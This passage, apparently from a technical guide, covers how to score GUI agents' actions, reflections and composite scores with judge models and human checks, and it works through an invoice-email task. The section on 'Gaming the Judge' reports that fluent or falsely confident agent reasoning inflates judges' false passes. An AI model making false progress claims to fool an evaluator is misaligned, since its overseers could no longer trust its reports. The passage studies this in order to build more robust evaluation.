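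If the evaluator has the screen's layout, a program can look up which element contains the point. The click at (488, 600) then becomes a click on "Delete", which can't be confused with "Send by email". Lee and colleagues avoid coordinates because their agents refer to web elements by identifiers such as a34. The lookup requires accurate element boundaries. Without them, a thin circle around the point is safer than a solid dot, which can cover a small icon. An unmarked close-up next to it lets the judge read whatever the circle obscures.

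### Choosing a scale

A yes-or-no verdict suits most executable parts of an action. The evaluator can compute the step success rate directly from these verdicts, without choosing a pass mark. However, a near miss and a disastrous error receive the same score.

A middle score can help when an answer contains several facts. Guan and colleagues built a model that predicts how an Office screen will look after an action, and they used GPT-5 to compare its descriptions with reference descriptions. In a single call, GPT-5 scores each of eight aspects, such as the toolbar, the main editing area and the status bar, as 0, 0.5 or 1 and writes a one-sentence note on each. A description that names the right toolbar tab but omits an important control can reasonably earn 0.5, but there is no similar middle score for clicking "Delete" instead of "Send by email". For actions, the researchers use a program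 that checks the type and arguments and accepts clicks within 25 pixels of the reference or inside the target's box.

The method gives a 1 to any aspect that neither description mentions, which inflates the scores. The eight weights add up to 8.0, and the side panel, navigation area and status bar account for 2.2 of that. If neither the prediction nor the reference mentions those three, the prediction starts with 28% of the marks. If it also names the right application, it scores 38% even if it gets the user's action, the title bar, the toolbar and the document wrong. This is the same mistake as giving an agent credit for blank coordinates on a typing step. The judge should be able to answer "does not apply", and the evaluator should leave that aspect out of the average.

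Longer scales require a pass mark, which can be hard to justify. Cheng and colleagues define a 4 as an action that is "very likely" to achieve the goal and a 5 as one that definitely will. While collecting data, they replaced any action that scored below 5. The finished agent predicts its own score on the same scale and, by default, asks for help only when that score is below 4. An action rated 4 would therefore be replaced during data collection, but the finished agent would carry it out without asking for help.

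Changing the judge can also change what the scores mean. When Cheng and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen-VL-Max as the judge and trained the agent on its scores, the share of steps on which the agent made the right decision about asking for help fell from 86.9% to 57.6%. A pass mark chosen for one judge model needs to be checked again if the judge changes.

A continuous score is the hardest to interpret. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, used one to test NAPsack, a tool that turns recordings of computer use into written lists of actions. Gemini 3.0 Flash compared each list with one that people had checked and gave an overall similarity from 0 to 1. The researchers print three examples, each scored against the same eight actions. Counting the entries that match exactly gives a rather different picture:

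| Judge's similarity score | Actions that match exactly | Exact matches as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| 0.52 | 1 of 8 | 0.13 |
| 0.15 | 1 of 8 | 0.13 |

The list that scored 0.52 gets credit for having the user open the right video and visit the right website, though by different clicks and in a different order. The list that scored 0.15 mostly describes other activities. The judge's distinction is sensible, and its average scores ranked four versions of the tool in the same order as two human markers did. But a developer can't tell from a score of 0.52 which actions were wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers treat predictions scoring at least 0.5 as well aligned with what the user did, a standard that a list with one exact match out of eight would meet.

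A graded score is easier to understand when it counts yes-or-no checks. A second judge in *UI-Oceanus* receives five predicted screen elements and checks whether each one appears on the real next screen. A score of 0.6 means it found three of the five.

### One verdict or one per field

Lee et al. and Zhang et al. use judges that return one verdict for the whole action. This lets the judges assess how the parts work together, but a rejection does not show whether the agent chose the wrong button or missed its target.

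*GUI Action Narrator* has GPT-4 extract the elements of a written description and mark each one 0 or 1 against the reference. A click has two elements (the kind of click and the object clicked), and a drag has five (the action, start, end, object and purpose). The list depends on the action type, so a click earns no credit for a missing end position.

The prompt also lists words to treat as equivalent, such as "button" and "icon" or "folder" and "file". Treating "folder" and "file" as equivalent would cause scoring errors in the invoice task, where right-clicking the folder opens a different menu from right-clicking the file. An evaluator should include only synonyms that are interchangeable in the tasks being tested.

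Separate verdicts can also mislead when a step has several valid actions. Suppose at step 3 the user could right-click the file to open its menu or left-click a "Share" button in the toolbar. If the agent left-clicks the file, its click type matches the second action and its location matches the first. A judge that considers each field alone could therefore accept both, even though the click neither opens the menu nor presses "Share". To prevent this, the judge should first name the valid action closest to the agent's and then compare every field with that action.

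The evaluator can request all the verdicts in one call or make a separate call for each field. A single call is cheaper. On the 9,987 steps in the AndroidControl test set, separate calls for type, button, location and text would mean up to 39,948 calls, most of them resending the same screenshot. In a single call, however, the model writes its verdicts in sequence, so an early one can influence the rest. For example, a judge may be more likely to reject the location after rejecting the button. Marking a few hundred steps both ways, and again with the fields in a different order, would show whether this happens often enough to justify the extra calls.

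The order of the verdict and the explanation can matter for the same reason. Lee and colleagues ask for the explanation first, so the judge can use it in reaching a score. Zhang and colleagues ask for the verdict first, so the judge can only use the explanation to justify a decision it has already made. This may make little difference if the model reasons privately before answering.

### A rubric for the invoice task

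For the invoice task, a program can do most of the scoring and send the judge model only the cases that require understanding the screen.

| Part | What the program does | When the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Format and action type | Converts names and key spellings to one style, then requires an exact match | The type differs from the reference |
| Button | Treats a missing button as "left", then requires an exact match | The button differs from the reference |
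| Location | Converts the coordinates and checks the target's box | The click falls outside the box |
| File name and email address | Requires an exact match | Never, if the action is otherwise the same as the reference |
| Free text, such as a message to Dana | Accepts an exact match | The wording differs |

The program accepts a step if every applicable part matches the reference action. It rejects a wrong address outright, since a judge might overlook a small spelling mistake. It sends any other mismatch to the judge, along with the instruction, the history, the agent's action, and the screenshot with the click circled and a close-up beside it. The judge sees the reference action only when it has to compare the meaning of free text.

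If the agent left-clicks the file at step 3, the judge returns:

```json
{
  "target": "the file invoice_march.pdf",
  "effect": "selects the file but opens no menu",
  "closest_valid_action": "right-click the same file",
  "action_type": 1,
  "button": 0,
  "location": 1,
  "text": null
}
```

A 1 means the part is right, a 0 means it is wrong, and null means it does not apply. The judge can also answer "unsure", which sends the step to a person. The target and effect come first so that the judge has to work out what the action does before marking it. The program then accepts the action only if every applicable part has a 1, so the judge cannot pass an action after marking one of its parts wrong.

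Here is how the rubric would mark an agent that makes several kinds of mistake:

| Step | Agent's action | Program | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right-clicks the file | Type differs from F2 | The menu offers "Rename" | Accept |
| 2 | Types invoice_march, then Enter | Matches | Not called | Accept |
| 3 | Left-clicks the file | Wrong button | Opens no menu | Reject |
| 4 | Left-clicks (488, 600) | Outside the box | Clicks "Delete" | Reject |
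| 5 | Types dana@exmaple.com | Wrong address | Not called | Reject |
| 6 | Left-clicks (1210, 215) | Inside the "Send" box | Not called | Accept |

The program alone would accept two of the six steps, or 33%. Adding the judge raises this to three of six, or 50%, because the judge accepts the right-click at step 1 as another way to rename the file. The judge agrees with the program's rejections at steps 3 and 4. The evaluator makes three judge calls instead of six.

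Under this arrangement the judge never sees a step that the program has accepted, so it can only raise the step success rate. If the program's location rule is too loose or the reference action is wrong, the false passes stay in the score. The program's rules should therefore be strict, and the evaluator should send the judge a random sample of accepted steps.

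## Scoring the agent's written reflection

The rubric for the invoice task does not score the reflection. An evaluator may want to score it separately, because it can show whether the agent noticed a mistake and how it planned to fix it.

A reflection typically describes the screen, checks whether the last action worked and plans the next one. Wang and colleagues included such reasoning in the training data for OpenCUA. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the screenshots from before and after each demonstrated action. If the action was wrong or redundant, Claude explained why, and the researchers left that step out of training. If it was right, Claude described what had changed. Claude then used these notes to write the reasoning for later steps, so the agent learned from examples with earlier mistakes identified.

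### Four things a judge can score

Suppose that in a live test the agent left-clicks the file at step 3, so no menu opens. A reference reflection for the new screen might read: "The left click selected the file but opened no menu. I will right-click the file." A judge could score the agent's own reflection on:

- resemblance to the reference text
- truth about the screen
- consistency with the action that follows
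- usefulness for recovery, meaning whether following the text would get the task back on track

The table scores four possible reflections. Resemblance is the word-level F1 score, and the toolbar has a working "Share" button.

| Reflection | Next action | Resemblance | True | Consistent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left click selected the file but opened no menu. I will right-click the file. | Left-clicks the file | 1.00 | Yes | No | Yes |
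| The left click selected the file and opened the menu. I will left-click "Send by email". | Left-clicks (488, 540) | 0.71 | No | Yes | No |
| The file is selected. I will left-click it again. | Left-clicks the file | 0.42 | Yes | Yes | No |
| No menu is showing. The toolbar has a Share button that can email this file. | Left-clicks "Share" | 0.27 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only reflection that is true, useful and followed by the right action has the lowest resemblance score. The reflection that describes a menu as open when none is scores 0.71 because it shares most of its words with the reference.

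*Don't Act Blindly* scores resemblance and truth separately when training its phone agent, VeriGUI. The agent predicts what each action will do, and the prediction is compared with a text written by GPT-4o. The comparison uses BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context. BERTScore might give the "Share" reflection more credit than word-level F1 does, but it doesn't check either text against the screen. For the truth score, the agent must say whether its previous action worked. It gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses 0.5 for wrongly reporting a failure, and loses 2 for wrongly reporting a success.

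Recovery from a failed action is hard to test on ordinary recordings, because the next screen always shows that the demonstrator's action worked. *Don't Act Blindly* creates failures by showing the agent an unchanged screen and a history that lists the action as already taken.

| Agent | Repeats the failed action | Takes a correct recovery action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% |
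| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 43.3% | 10.7% |

GPT-5.1 rarely repeats a failed action, but it recovers less than half as often as UI-TARS-7B. It may recognize the failure and then miss the target, since its location score on ordinary AndroidControl steps was only 30.0%. A judge scoring the reflection should therefore assess whether the plan would work if the agent carried it out accurately. The test covers only failures that leave the screen unchanged, so it doesn't measure how well an agent recovers from a mistake that changes it, such as clicking "Delete".

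### When the text and the action disagree

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, measured how often phone agents reason correctly but act wrongly, and the reverse. They gave each agent's reasoning, along with the screenshot and history, to a model that predicted which action the reasoning implied. They then compared both the implied action and the executed action with the reference. Here is how 100 steps might divide:

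| | Executed action right | Executed action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Implied action right | 60 | 15 |
| Implied action wrong | 5 | 20 |

The reasoning is right on 75 steps and the action on 65. They disagree more often than this ten-point difference suggests, because on 20 steps only one of the two is right. They may also disagree on some of the 20 steps where both are wrong, but this method does not count those disagreements.

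Dong and colleagues tested 18 combinations of agent and dataset. In 14 of them, the actions implied by the agent's reasoning were right more often than the actions it executed. On AndroidControl, even the largest UI-TARS models, with 72 billion parameters, reasoned correctly but acted wrongly on more than 10% of steps.

Some of these mismatches may come from the method. The predicting model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, is a phone agent that can see the screen, so it can work out the right action even when the agent's reasoning is vague. It may also place a click more accurately than the agent did. The researchers checked its verdicts against human labels on a sample of 1,800 steps and found high accuracy. But they dropped every case where the two annotators disagreed or either found the step undecidable, and those are probably the hardest cases for the model too.

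Comparing the agent's written reasoning with its action helps diagnose errors. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) classes a missed click as a location error only if the agent's reasoning names the same target as the reference. An agent that clicks "Delete" at step 4 has made a location error if it wrote "I will choose Send by email", but has the wrong plan if it wrote "I will delete this copy".

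This diagnosis assumes that the text guides the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested this assumption by combining the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action. With about 90% of the other reasoning in place, the model's preferred action matched that reasoning in 68.9% of 396 pairs, compared with 98.5% of 396 control pairs in which the prompt and the reasoning pointed to the same action. The text therefore strongly influences what the agent does but does not fully determine it.

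### A prompt that rewards reflection

*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a scoring prompt with a criterion called "Reflection Usage". Under this criterion, the judge should reward an agent for using reflection to improve on past mistakes and penalise it for ignoring the reflection's findings. The other five criteria cover progress, errors, efficiency, repetition and fit with the plan. The judge sees the agent's raw output, the result of the action and the earlier steps. It writes an analysis, then gives the step a single score from 0 to 10.

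That score cannot show whether the reflection was good, because a 6 could mean a sound reflection before a weak action or a weak reflection before a sound action. The prompt has no instruction to check the reflection's claims against what the agent observed, or to compare the stated plan with the action. It also limits scores of 9 and 10 to steps with "strong reflection use", but an agent that correctly presses F2 at step 1 has no earlier mistake to reflect on.

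The paper's own results give little reason to reward reflection for its own sake. A separate model wrote reflections for an agent answering the 165 questions in GAIA, a test that involves searching the web and reading files.

| When the agent received a reflection | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.76% | 92 |
| At every step | 55.15% | 91 |
| When a step scored below 8 | 53.33% | 88 |
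| When a step scored below 5 | 52.12% | 86 |
| When a step scored below 2 | 56.36% | 93 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that an agent benefits from reflection at the right moments. But their best setting beat no reflection by a single question, which could easily be chance.

An evaluator can learn more by asking the judge separate yes-or-no questions. The judge lists the reflection's claims about the screen and marks each one true or false, then says whether the action matches the plan. It answers the question about recovery only if the previous action failed, and otherwise returns "does not apply".

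### How closely a judge's scores match people's

In *Beyond One Path*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2026) compared a judge model's scores with people's on this kind of text. Their agents played text-based escape-room games and wrote a thought before each action. For attempts that had not immediately succeeded, the judge scored originality, how fully the thought explained its mechanism (elaboration), and whether it justified the action (groundedness). Two graduate annotators scored 296 of the same thought-and-action records on these three criteria, giving 888 comparisons.

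| Criterion | Pairwise agreement | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.8988 | 0.6371 |
| Elaboration | 0.8637 | 0.6227 |
| Originality | 0.7717 | 0.4094 |
| All three | 0.8447 | 0.5564 |

The correlation of 0.5564 between the judge's scores and the human scores is easier to interpret than the overall pairwise agreement of 0.8447, because the paper gives no formula for the agreement figure. Squaring the correlation gives 0.31, so a straight-line fit to the judge's scores would account for about 31% of the variation in the human scores. Park and colleagues accordingly use the scores mainly to compare averages and do not claim that the judge matches people on individual records. For a computer-use agent, an average over hundreds of reflections may be informative even when the score for a single reflection, such as the one at step 3, is not.

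Of the three criteria, groundedness comes closest to measuring whether the text matches the action, and it has the highest agreement. None of the three measures whether the thought describes the surroundings correctly, so the study does not show how well a judge would check a reflection against a screenshot.

### Whether fluent reasoning sways the judge

A judge that reads the reflection may also become more lenient about the action. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on 800 attempts at web tasks by rewriting the agents' reasoning, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged, and asking nine judge models whether each attempt had succeeded.

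A more confident style alone raised the rate of false passes by 5 to 10 percentage points. False claims of progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase from 27 points to 18. Judges that were better at interpreting images, such as o4-mini, were misled less. All nine judges are at least a year old, so newer models may do better. An evaluator can't infer that from their ordinary accuracy, though, because judges with similar F1 scores on the original reasoning differed widely in how much the rewritten text misled them.

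Hiding the reasoning removes this influence, but it also lowered the share of real successes that the judges recognised (recall) by as much as 13 points. The judges may have needed the reasoning to interpret the actions, according to the paper. Hiding it may do less harm for a single step if the judge sees the click circled on the screenshot. It is safer to have the judge mark the executable parts without the reflection, save those marks, and then score the reflection in a separate call. The evaluator can also rewrite the reflections for a sample of wrong actions in a more confident style and count how many verdicts on those actions change.

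### What happens when the agent writes no reasoning

*GUI-Libra* examines how an agent performs when it stops writing its reasoning. It tests a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after supervised training on examples and again after further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct actions. The first two tests in the table use recorded steps from websites (MM-Mind2Web-v2) and phones (AndroidControl-v2, where the model is given only the overall goal). AndroidWorld is a live phone test.

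| Training | Reasoning in training | Reasoning in the test | MM-Mind2Web-v2, steps | AndroidControl-v2, steps | AndroidWorld, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | Yes | Yes | 32.0% | 44.5% | 13.0% |
| Supervised only | Yes | No | 37.1% | 42.7% | 8.7% |
| Both stages | Yes | Yes | 42.7% | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| Both stages | Yes | No | 42.5% | 52.0% | 18.3% |
| Both stages | No | No | 43.4% | 48.7% | 12.2% |

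Without written reasoning, the supervised model's step score on websites rose by 5.1 points, but its live task success on AndroidWorld fell from 13.0% to 8.7%. One likely reason for the rise is that long reasoning made this model's clicks less accurate. In a separate test of finding items on the screen, it was right 81.0% of the time without reasoning and 76.2% with it. The fall in task success is less certain than it looks because it involves few tasks. The percentages fit a test of 115 tasks, so the fall would be from 15 completed tasks to 10.

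The result for the fully trained model is stronger. Leaving reasoning out of both training and testing cut its success rate from 25.2% to 12.2% (from 29 tasks to 14), while its score on websites barely changed. Training with reasoning but testing without it produced about half of that drop. The score on recorded phone steps also fell, by 7.1 points, so the website score may have held steady partly because websites differ from phones, as well as because recorded tests differ from live ones.

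These results suggest that writing the reasoning helped the agent finish tasks, but they do not show that better reasoning would have helped more. During reinforcement learning, the reward depended on whether the reasoning was present in the required format and whether the action matched the reference, but not on whether the reasoning was true. Removing the reasoning also removes the computation of writing it. Gan and colleagues' experiment with guides from the wrong step shows that the content of such text can change the next action, but it measured only single steps. To test whether the quality of the reasoning affects task success, researchers would need to replace some of an agent's true reflections with false ones of the same length and run both versions on the same live tasks.

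## Combining the parts into one number

An evaluator who has marked the action type, button, location, text and reflection separately often wants one score for comparing agents. The same marks for a step can produce a score of 0.76 or 0, depending on the formula used to combine them.

### Three formulas

Let $s_k$ be the score for part *k*, from 0 to 1, and let $w_k$ be its weight. The weighted average is

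$$S_{\text{average}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In a weighted average, a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. Guan and colleagues use such an average to check how often an agent chooses the same action from a predicted description of the screen as from the real screenshot. The action type and the decision to continue or stop each count for a quarter, and the arguments count for half. An action with the wrong target can therefore still score 0.5. An agent could average 0.5 by matching half the actions completely, or without matching any completely.

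The product is

$$S_{\text{product}} = \prod_{k \in E} s_k$$

where *E* is the set of executable parts that apply to the step. If every part scores 0 or 1, the product is 1 only when all of them are right, and its mean over all steps is the step success rate. Graded scores make the product harder to interpret. Three parts that each score 0.8 multiply to 0.51, although none of them failed. It is better to turn each part into a pass or fail before multiplying.

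The gate gives credit for arguments only if the action type is right:

$$S_{\text{gate}} = w_{\text{type}}\, s_{\text{type}} + w_{\text{arguments}}\, s_{\text{type}}\, s_{\text{arguments}}$$

*MobileForge* (2026) uses this formula as a training reward for phone agents. An agent earns no credit for an action's arguments if it chose the wrong kind of action. If it correctly chooses to click but clicks the wrong thing, it still earns credit for choosing to click.

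Developers also mix the formulas. The training reward in *GUI-Libra* is a weighted average with a product inside it:

$$r = 0.1\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.9\, \left(r_{\text{type}} \times r_{\text{value}} \times r_{\text{location}}\right)$$

An action's value is usually typed text. The format score is 1 if a program can parse the answer and 0 otherwise. A well-formed answer earns a reward of 1 if every part is right and 0.1 if any part is wrong. If all its answers are well formed, an agent with a step success rate of 50% has a mean reward of 0.55. The paper uses this reward only for training and reports step success separately.

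### Scoring one failed click

Suppose the agent left-clicks "Delete" instead of "Send by email" at step 4 of the invoice task. The action type and mouse button are right, so each scores 1, but the coordinates are wrong and score 0. The step has no text, so the evaluator gives the text part a 1. The judge gives the reflection 0.8.

| Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average, empty text field counted as 1 | (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0.8) / 5 | 0.76 |
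| Equal-weight average, empty text field dropped | (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.8) / 4 | 0.70 |
| Gate, half for type and half for arguments | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 × 0 | 0.50 |
| *GUI-Libra*'s reward | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 × 1 × 0) | 0.10 |
| Product of the executable parts | 1 × 1 × 0 | 0 |

On a working computer, this click could delete the invoice. Only the product gives it no credit.

A graded location score can make the result look even better. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026) trains phone agents with a gated reward that gives up to half a point each for the format, the action type and the arguments. For a click, the argument score falls in proportion to the distance from the reference point and reaches zero only when that distance equals the screen's diagonal. The click on "Delete" is 60 pixels too low on a 1920 by 1080 screen, so its argument score would be 0.96 out of 1 and its total reward 1.48 out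 of 1.5.

An average can behave like a product if the evaluator sets a high enough pass mark. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) combines a score for one action with a score for the group of actions it belongs to. Multiplying the two scores with a pass mark of 0.5 gave the same results on every reported measure as averaging them with a pass mark of 0.8. Two equally weighted scores can average 0.8 only if both are at least 0.6, so neither can be a clear failure. With five equally weighted parts, the average can reach 0.8 even if one part scores zero, so the pass mark would have to be higher. Raising the pass mark helps only with pass-or-fail verdicts. If the evaluator reports the mean of the raw averages instead, the failed click still counts as 0.76.

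### Fields that do not apply

Counting an empty field as 1 raises the average from 0.70 to 0.76, but it doesn't change a product.

Training rewards often give full marks for arguments that an action does not need. *HiconAgent* (2025) does this for actions such as pressing the Back button, but only if the agent chose the right action type. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) gives the coordinate reward to any answer that declares the task complete, because such an answer has no coordinates. The formula as written does not require that action to be correct, so an agent that wrongly stops at step 4 would earn the coordinate reward, while an agent that tried to click "Send by email" and missed would not.

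An evaluator should therefore drop a field only when both the agent's action and the valid action it is compared with leave it empty. If the agent adds text where none belongs, the text should score 0.

Dropping fields gives the remaining parts more weight. With equal weights, the reflection makes up a quarter of the score on a click step (type, button, coordinates and reflection) but a third on a typing step (type, text and reflection). Reporting the reflection separately from the composite score avoids this.

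### How the worse agent can score higher

Suppose two agents take a test made up entirely of clicks. Both always choose the correct action type and button, and the evaluator scores the empty text field as 1. Agent A hits the target 90% of the time, and its reflections score 0.5. Agent B hits the target 70% of the time, and its reflections score 1.

| How the evaluator combines the scores | Agent A | Agent B |
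|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average of all five parts | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| The same, with the empty text field dropped | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| The same, with coordinates given triple weight | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Equal-weight average of type, button and coordinates | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Share of steps with every executable part right | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Agent B has the higher five-part average. But suppose a task takes ten clicks, all of which must succeed, and errors are independent. Agent A, which gets 90% of clicks right, then finishes about 35% of tasks (0.9¹⁰), and Agent B, which gets 70% right, finishes about 3% (0.7¹⁰).

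Agent A scores 0.2 higher than agent B on coordinates, and B scores 0.5 higher on reflections, so A leads only if coordinates have more than 2.5 times the weight of reflections. Removing reflections from the score puts A ahead but understates its lead, because the two parts that both agents always get right shrink a 20-point difference in successful clicks to 7 points.

Published results contain similar reversals even without a reflection score. The table compares two agents from *Don't Act Blindly* on AndroidControl and two from *GUICourse* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2024) on multi-step web tasks. The argument score covers location or text for the first pair and only click location for the second.

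| Agent | Type right | Argument right | Mean of the two | Whole step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-R1-3B | 62.4% | 50.4% | 56.4% | 30.3% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 67.7% | 42.2% | 55.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen-GUI | 68.9% | 52.5% | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| MiniCPM-GUI, low resolution | 62.3% | 42.0% | 52.2% | 48.6% |

UI-R1-3B has a higher mean than OS-Atlas-7B but gets fewer whole steps right. Qwen-GUI scores higher than MiniCPM-GUI on both components, so no weighting of the two scores could put MiniCPM-GUI ahead, yet MiniCPM-GUI gets slightly more whole steps right. This difference in whole steps is only 1.8 points on about 1,000 test samples and could be due to chance.

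Reversals are possible because component scores do not show which steps the agent got right. If an agent chooses the right type on 70 of 100 steps and the right arguments on 60, it could get both right on as few as 30 steps or as many as 60. The components may also cover different steps, since a click score leaves out typing and scrolling. An evaluator therefore has to compute the whole-step rate from the individual steps rather than from the component averages.

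Some steps contain several actions, whose scores must also be combined. Chen and colleagues average the scores of the actions within a step, but count the step as successful only if every action succeeds. This approach would suit current models that return batches of actions. However, their method compares only as many predicted actions as the reference contains, so an agent that makes the right click and then a harmful one could pass. An evaluator of batches should also check for extra actions.

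### How the mix of actions changes the score

Clicks make up about 60% of the training steps in *GUI-Libra* and 62% of the AndroidControl test in *Don't Act Blindly*. VeriGUI-3B, the smaller agent trained in the second paper, gets 44.2% of click steps and 80.9% of scroll steps right.

VeriGUI-3B's score therefore depends heavily on the mix of actions in the test. At these rates, its step success rate would be 58.9% on a test with 60% clicks and 40% scrolls, but 51.5% on one with 80% clicks and 20% scrolls. A weaker agent can score higher on a different test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is worse at both clicks (40.2%) and scrolls (78.6%), but it would score 63.2% on a test with 40% clicks and 60% scrolls.

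The paper also separates errors of type from errors in the arguments. For VeriGUI-3B:

| | Clicks | Text entry |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action type | 11.4% | 56.2% |
| Right type, wrong location or text | 44.4% | 9.1% |
| Whole step right | 44.2% | 34.7% |

The agent usually chooses to click when it should, but often misses the target. When it should type, it chooses a different action more than half the time, though it usually enters the right text when it does type. Training it to locate targets better would therefore improve its clicks but do little for its typing. A single average over both kinds of step would hide this difference.

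These figures do not quite fit the paper's overall scores. If 62% of steps are clicks, clicks with the right type but the wrong location make up 27.5% of all steps. But the agent's overall type score is 72.2% and its step success rate is 46.6%, so only 25.6% of steps can have the right type and still fail. The figures can agree only if clicks make up less than about 58% of steps, which Wu and colleagues' count of 51% would satisfy.

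Using macro-F1 across the action types can limit the influence of clicks. *Desktop-Delta Bench* does this in a test where models classify an action as one of five types based on the screen before and after it. Clicks account for 70.8% of the samples, but a model that always answers "click" has a macro-F1 of only 0.17. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scores 0.80.

Equal weighting makes rare actions very influential. Scrolls are 2.1% of the samples, or about 33 of 1,550, but they determine a fifth of the macro-F1, so a few lucky or unlucky answers on scrolls can noticeably change the total. To predict performance in a particular office, evaluators should instead weight the action types by how often they occur in its work.

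### Averaging over steps or over tasks

The ranking can also change depending on whether the evaluator pools all the steps or averages within each task first. Suppose a test has one two-step task and one ten-step task. Over many runs, agent C succeeds at 90% of the steps in the short task and 60% in the long one, while agent D succeeds at 70% in both. C leads by 75% to 70% with task averages, but D leads by 70% to 65% with pooled steps.

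Averaging over tasks also gives more weight to first steps when tasks differ in length. In a test with one six-step task and one two-step task, the two first steps carry a quarter of the weight if the evaluator pools all steps and a third if it averages by task. First steps tend to be harder because the agent has no history to guide it. In *Don't Act Blindly*, VeriGUI-3B gets 41.5% of first steps and 46.6% of all steps right, while UI-TARS-7B gets 40.2% and 47.7%. VeriGUI-3B is ahead on first steps but behind overall, so which agent ranks higher could depend on the averaging method.

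### Where partial credit helps

Partial credit can help an agent learn. GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to the same step and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If every answer in a group misses the target, multiplying the part scores gives them all the same reward, and the agent learns nothing from comparing them. A score that falls with distance from the target gives closer misses a higher reward, though even the closest may still press the wrong button. *HiconAgent* uses a graded location reward for this purpose.

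Rewarding more than the action can also help. *Don't Act Blindly* trained VeriGUI-3B with a reward for the action alone and got a step success rate of 42.9%. Adding a reward for correctly judging whether the previous action had worked raised the rate to 44.2%. Adding another for predicting the action's effect, which the agent could earn only if the action was right, raised it to 46.6%. Step success does not include the extra rewards, so these gains reflect better actions. A rise in the total training reward could have come from either better actions or better predictions.

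Component scores can also show what a change to an agent has improved. Chen and colleagues trained versions of MiniCPM-GUI with and without 10 million annotated web pages, which were meant to teach it to read and locate text. On single-step web tasks, the extra data left the action-type score almost unchanged, at about 92%, but raised click accuracy from 49.8% to 74.9% and the step success rate from 52.8% to 70.6%. The mean of the type and click scores would have risen by 12 points, without showing that the gain came from click accuracy.

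### Reporting the scores

The component table should come first, with the number of steps behind each figure and the whole-step rate beside it. The agent that made several kinds of mistake under the invoice rubric would have this report:

| Part | Steps where it applies | Right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action type | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Button | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Location | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Text | 2 | 1 | 50% |
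| Every executable part | 6 | 3 | 50% |

The button and location apply to four steps because the agent right-clicked at step 1, where the demonstrator pressed F2.

An evaluator could honestly report several averages for this agent. The mean of the four component shares is 75%. Averaging the applicable parts within each step, then averaging the six steps, gives 81%. Counting empty fields as correct gives 88%. A reader who sees only a component score of 88% can't tell that half the steps failed.

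An evaluator who reports a composite score should recompute it with other reasonable weights and check whether the ranking changes. In *Don't Act Blindly*, OS-Genesis-7B leads OS-Atlas-7B by 35.7% to 35.5% on step success. Giving equal weight to the six action types in the paper's breakdown puts OS-Atlas-7B ahead, by 34.2% to 34.0%. These results suggest that the two agents are about equal. If reweighting reverses a larger gap, the evaluator should report both rankings and the weights that produce each.

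A combined score should be named as carefully as its parts are weighted. Guan and colleagues describe one set of results as "task completion rates", but their appendix defines the score as the share of 339 steps on which the type, status and arguments all match the reference. Reports should therefore call GPT-4o's score of 45.6% without the researchers' screen-prediction model a step success rate.

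## Checking the judge's step scores against people

A judge model's mistakes in marking an agent's actions carry over into every score that uses those marks. An evaluator can estimate how often the judge is wrong by having people mark a sample of the same steps. The check should cover each part of an action separately, because a judge that compares typed text accurately may still be poor at telling whether a click hit its target.

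### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample of steps contains too few of the judge's rejections. If the judge accepts 80% of steps and a tenth of all steps involve typing, 100 random steps will include about 20 rejections, and perhaps two of those will involve typing. The evaluator should instead group the steps by action type and by the judge's verdict, then draw enough from each group to measure how often people agree with the judge.

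The results then need weighting. Suppose the judge accepts 800 of an agent's 1,000 steps, and people check 200 of the accepted steps and all 200 rejected ones.

| | Steps checked | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts (800 steps) | 200 | 183 | 17 |
| Judge rejects (200 steps) | 200 | 38 | 162 |

People checked one in four of the steps the judge accepted, so each of those checked steps counts four times. By this estimate, people would accept 770 of the 1,000 steps (4 × 183 + 38). The judge accepts 732 of those, so its recall (sensitivity) is 95%. People would reject the other 230 steps, and the judge rejects 162 of them, so its specificity is 70%. Counting every checked step once would give 83% and 91% instead, making the judge seem strict when it is lenient.

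The same calculation works for a single field if the evaluator uses only the steps where that field applies. Under the invoice rubric, a program scores the easy steps and the judge scores only the mismatches. The evaluator should report the judge's accuracy on the mismatches alone, because including the easy steps would overstate it.

### Labelling the steps

Two people should label each step independently, using the same instruction, history, screenshot and action that the judge received. They should not see the judge's verdict, because it could sway them.

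Wang and colleagues found that reviewers for OSWorld-Pro struggled to check other people's labels. The reviewers were good at pointing out particular mistakes, but a single task took 5 to 20 hours to label, and they could not comment on everything. The researchers therefore changed the procedure so that each reviewer labeled the whole task before seeing the other person's labels.

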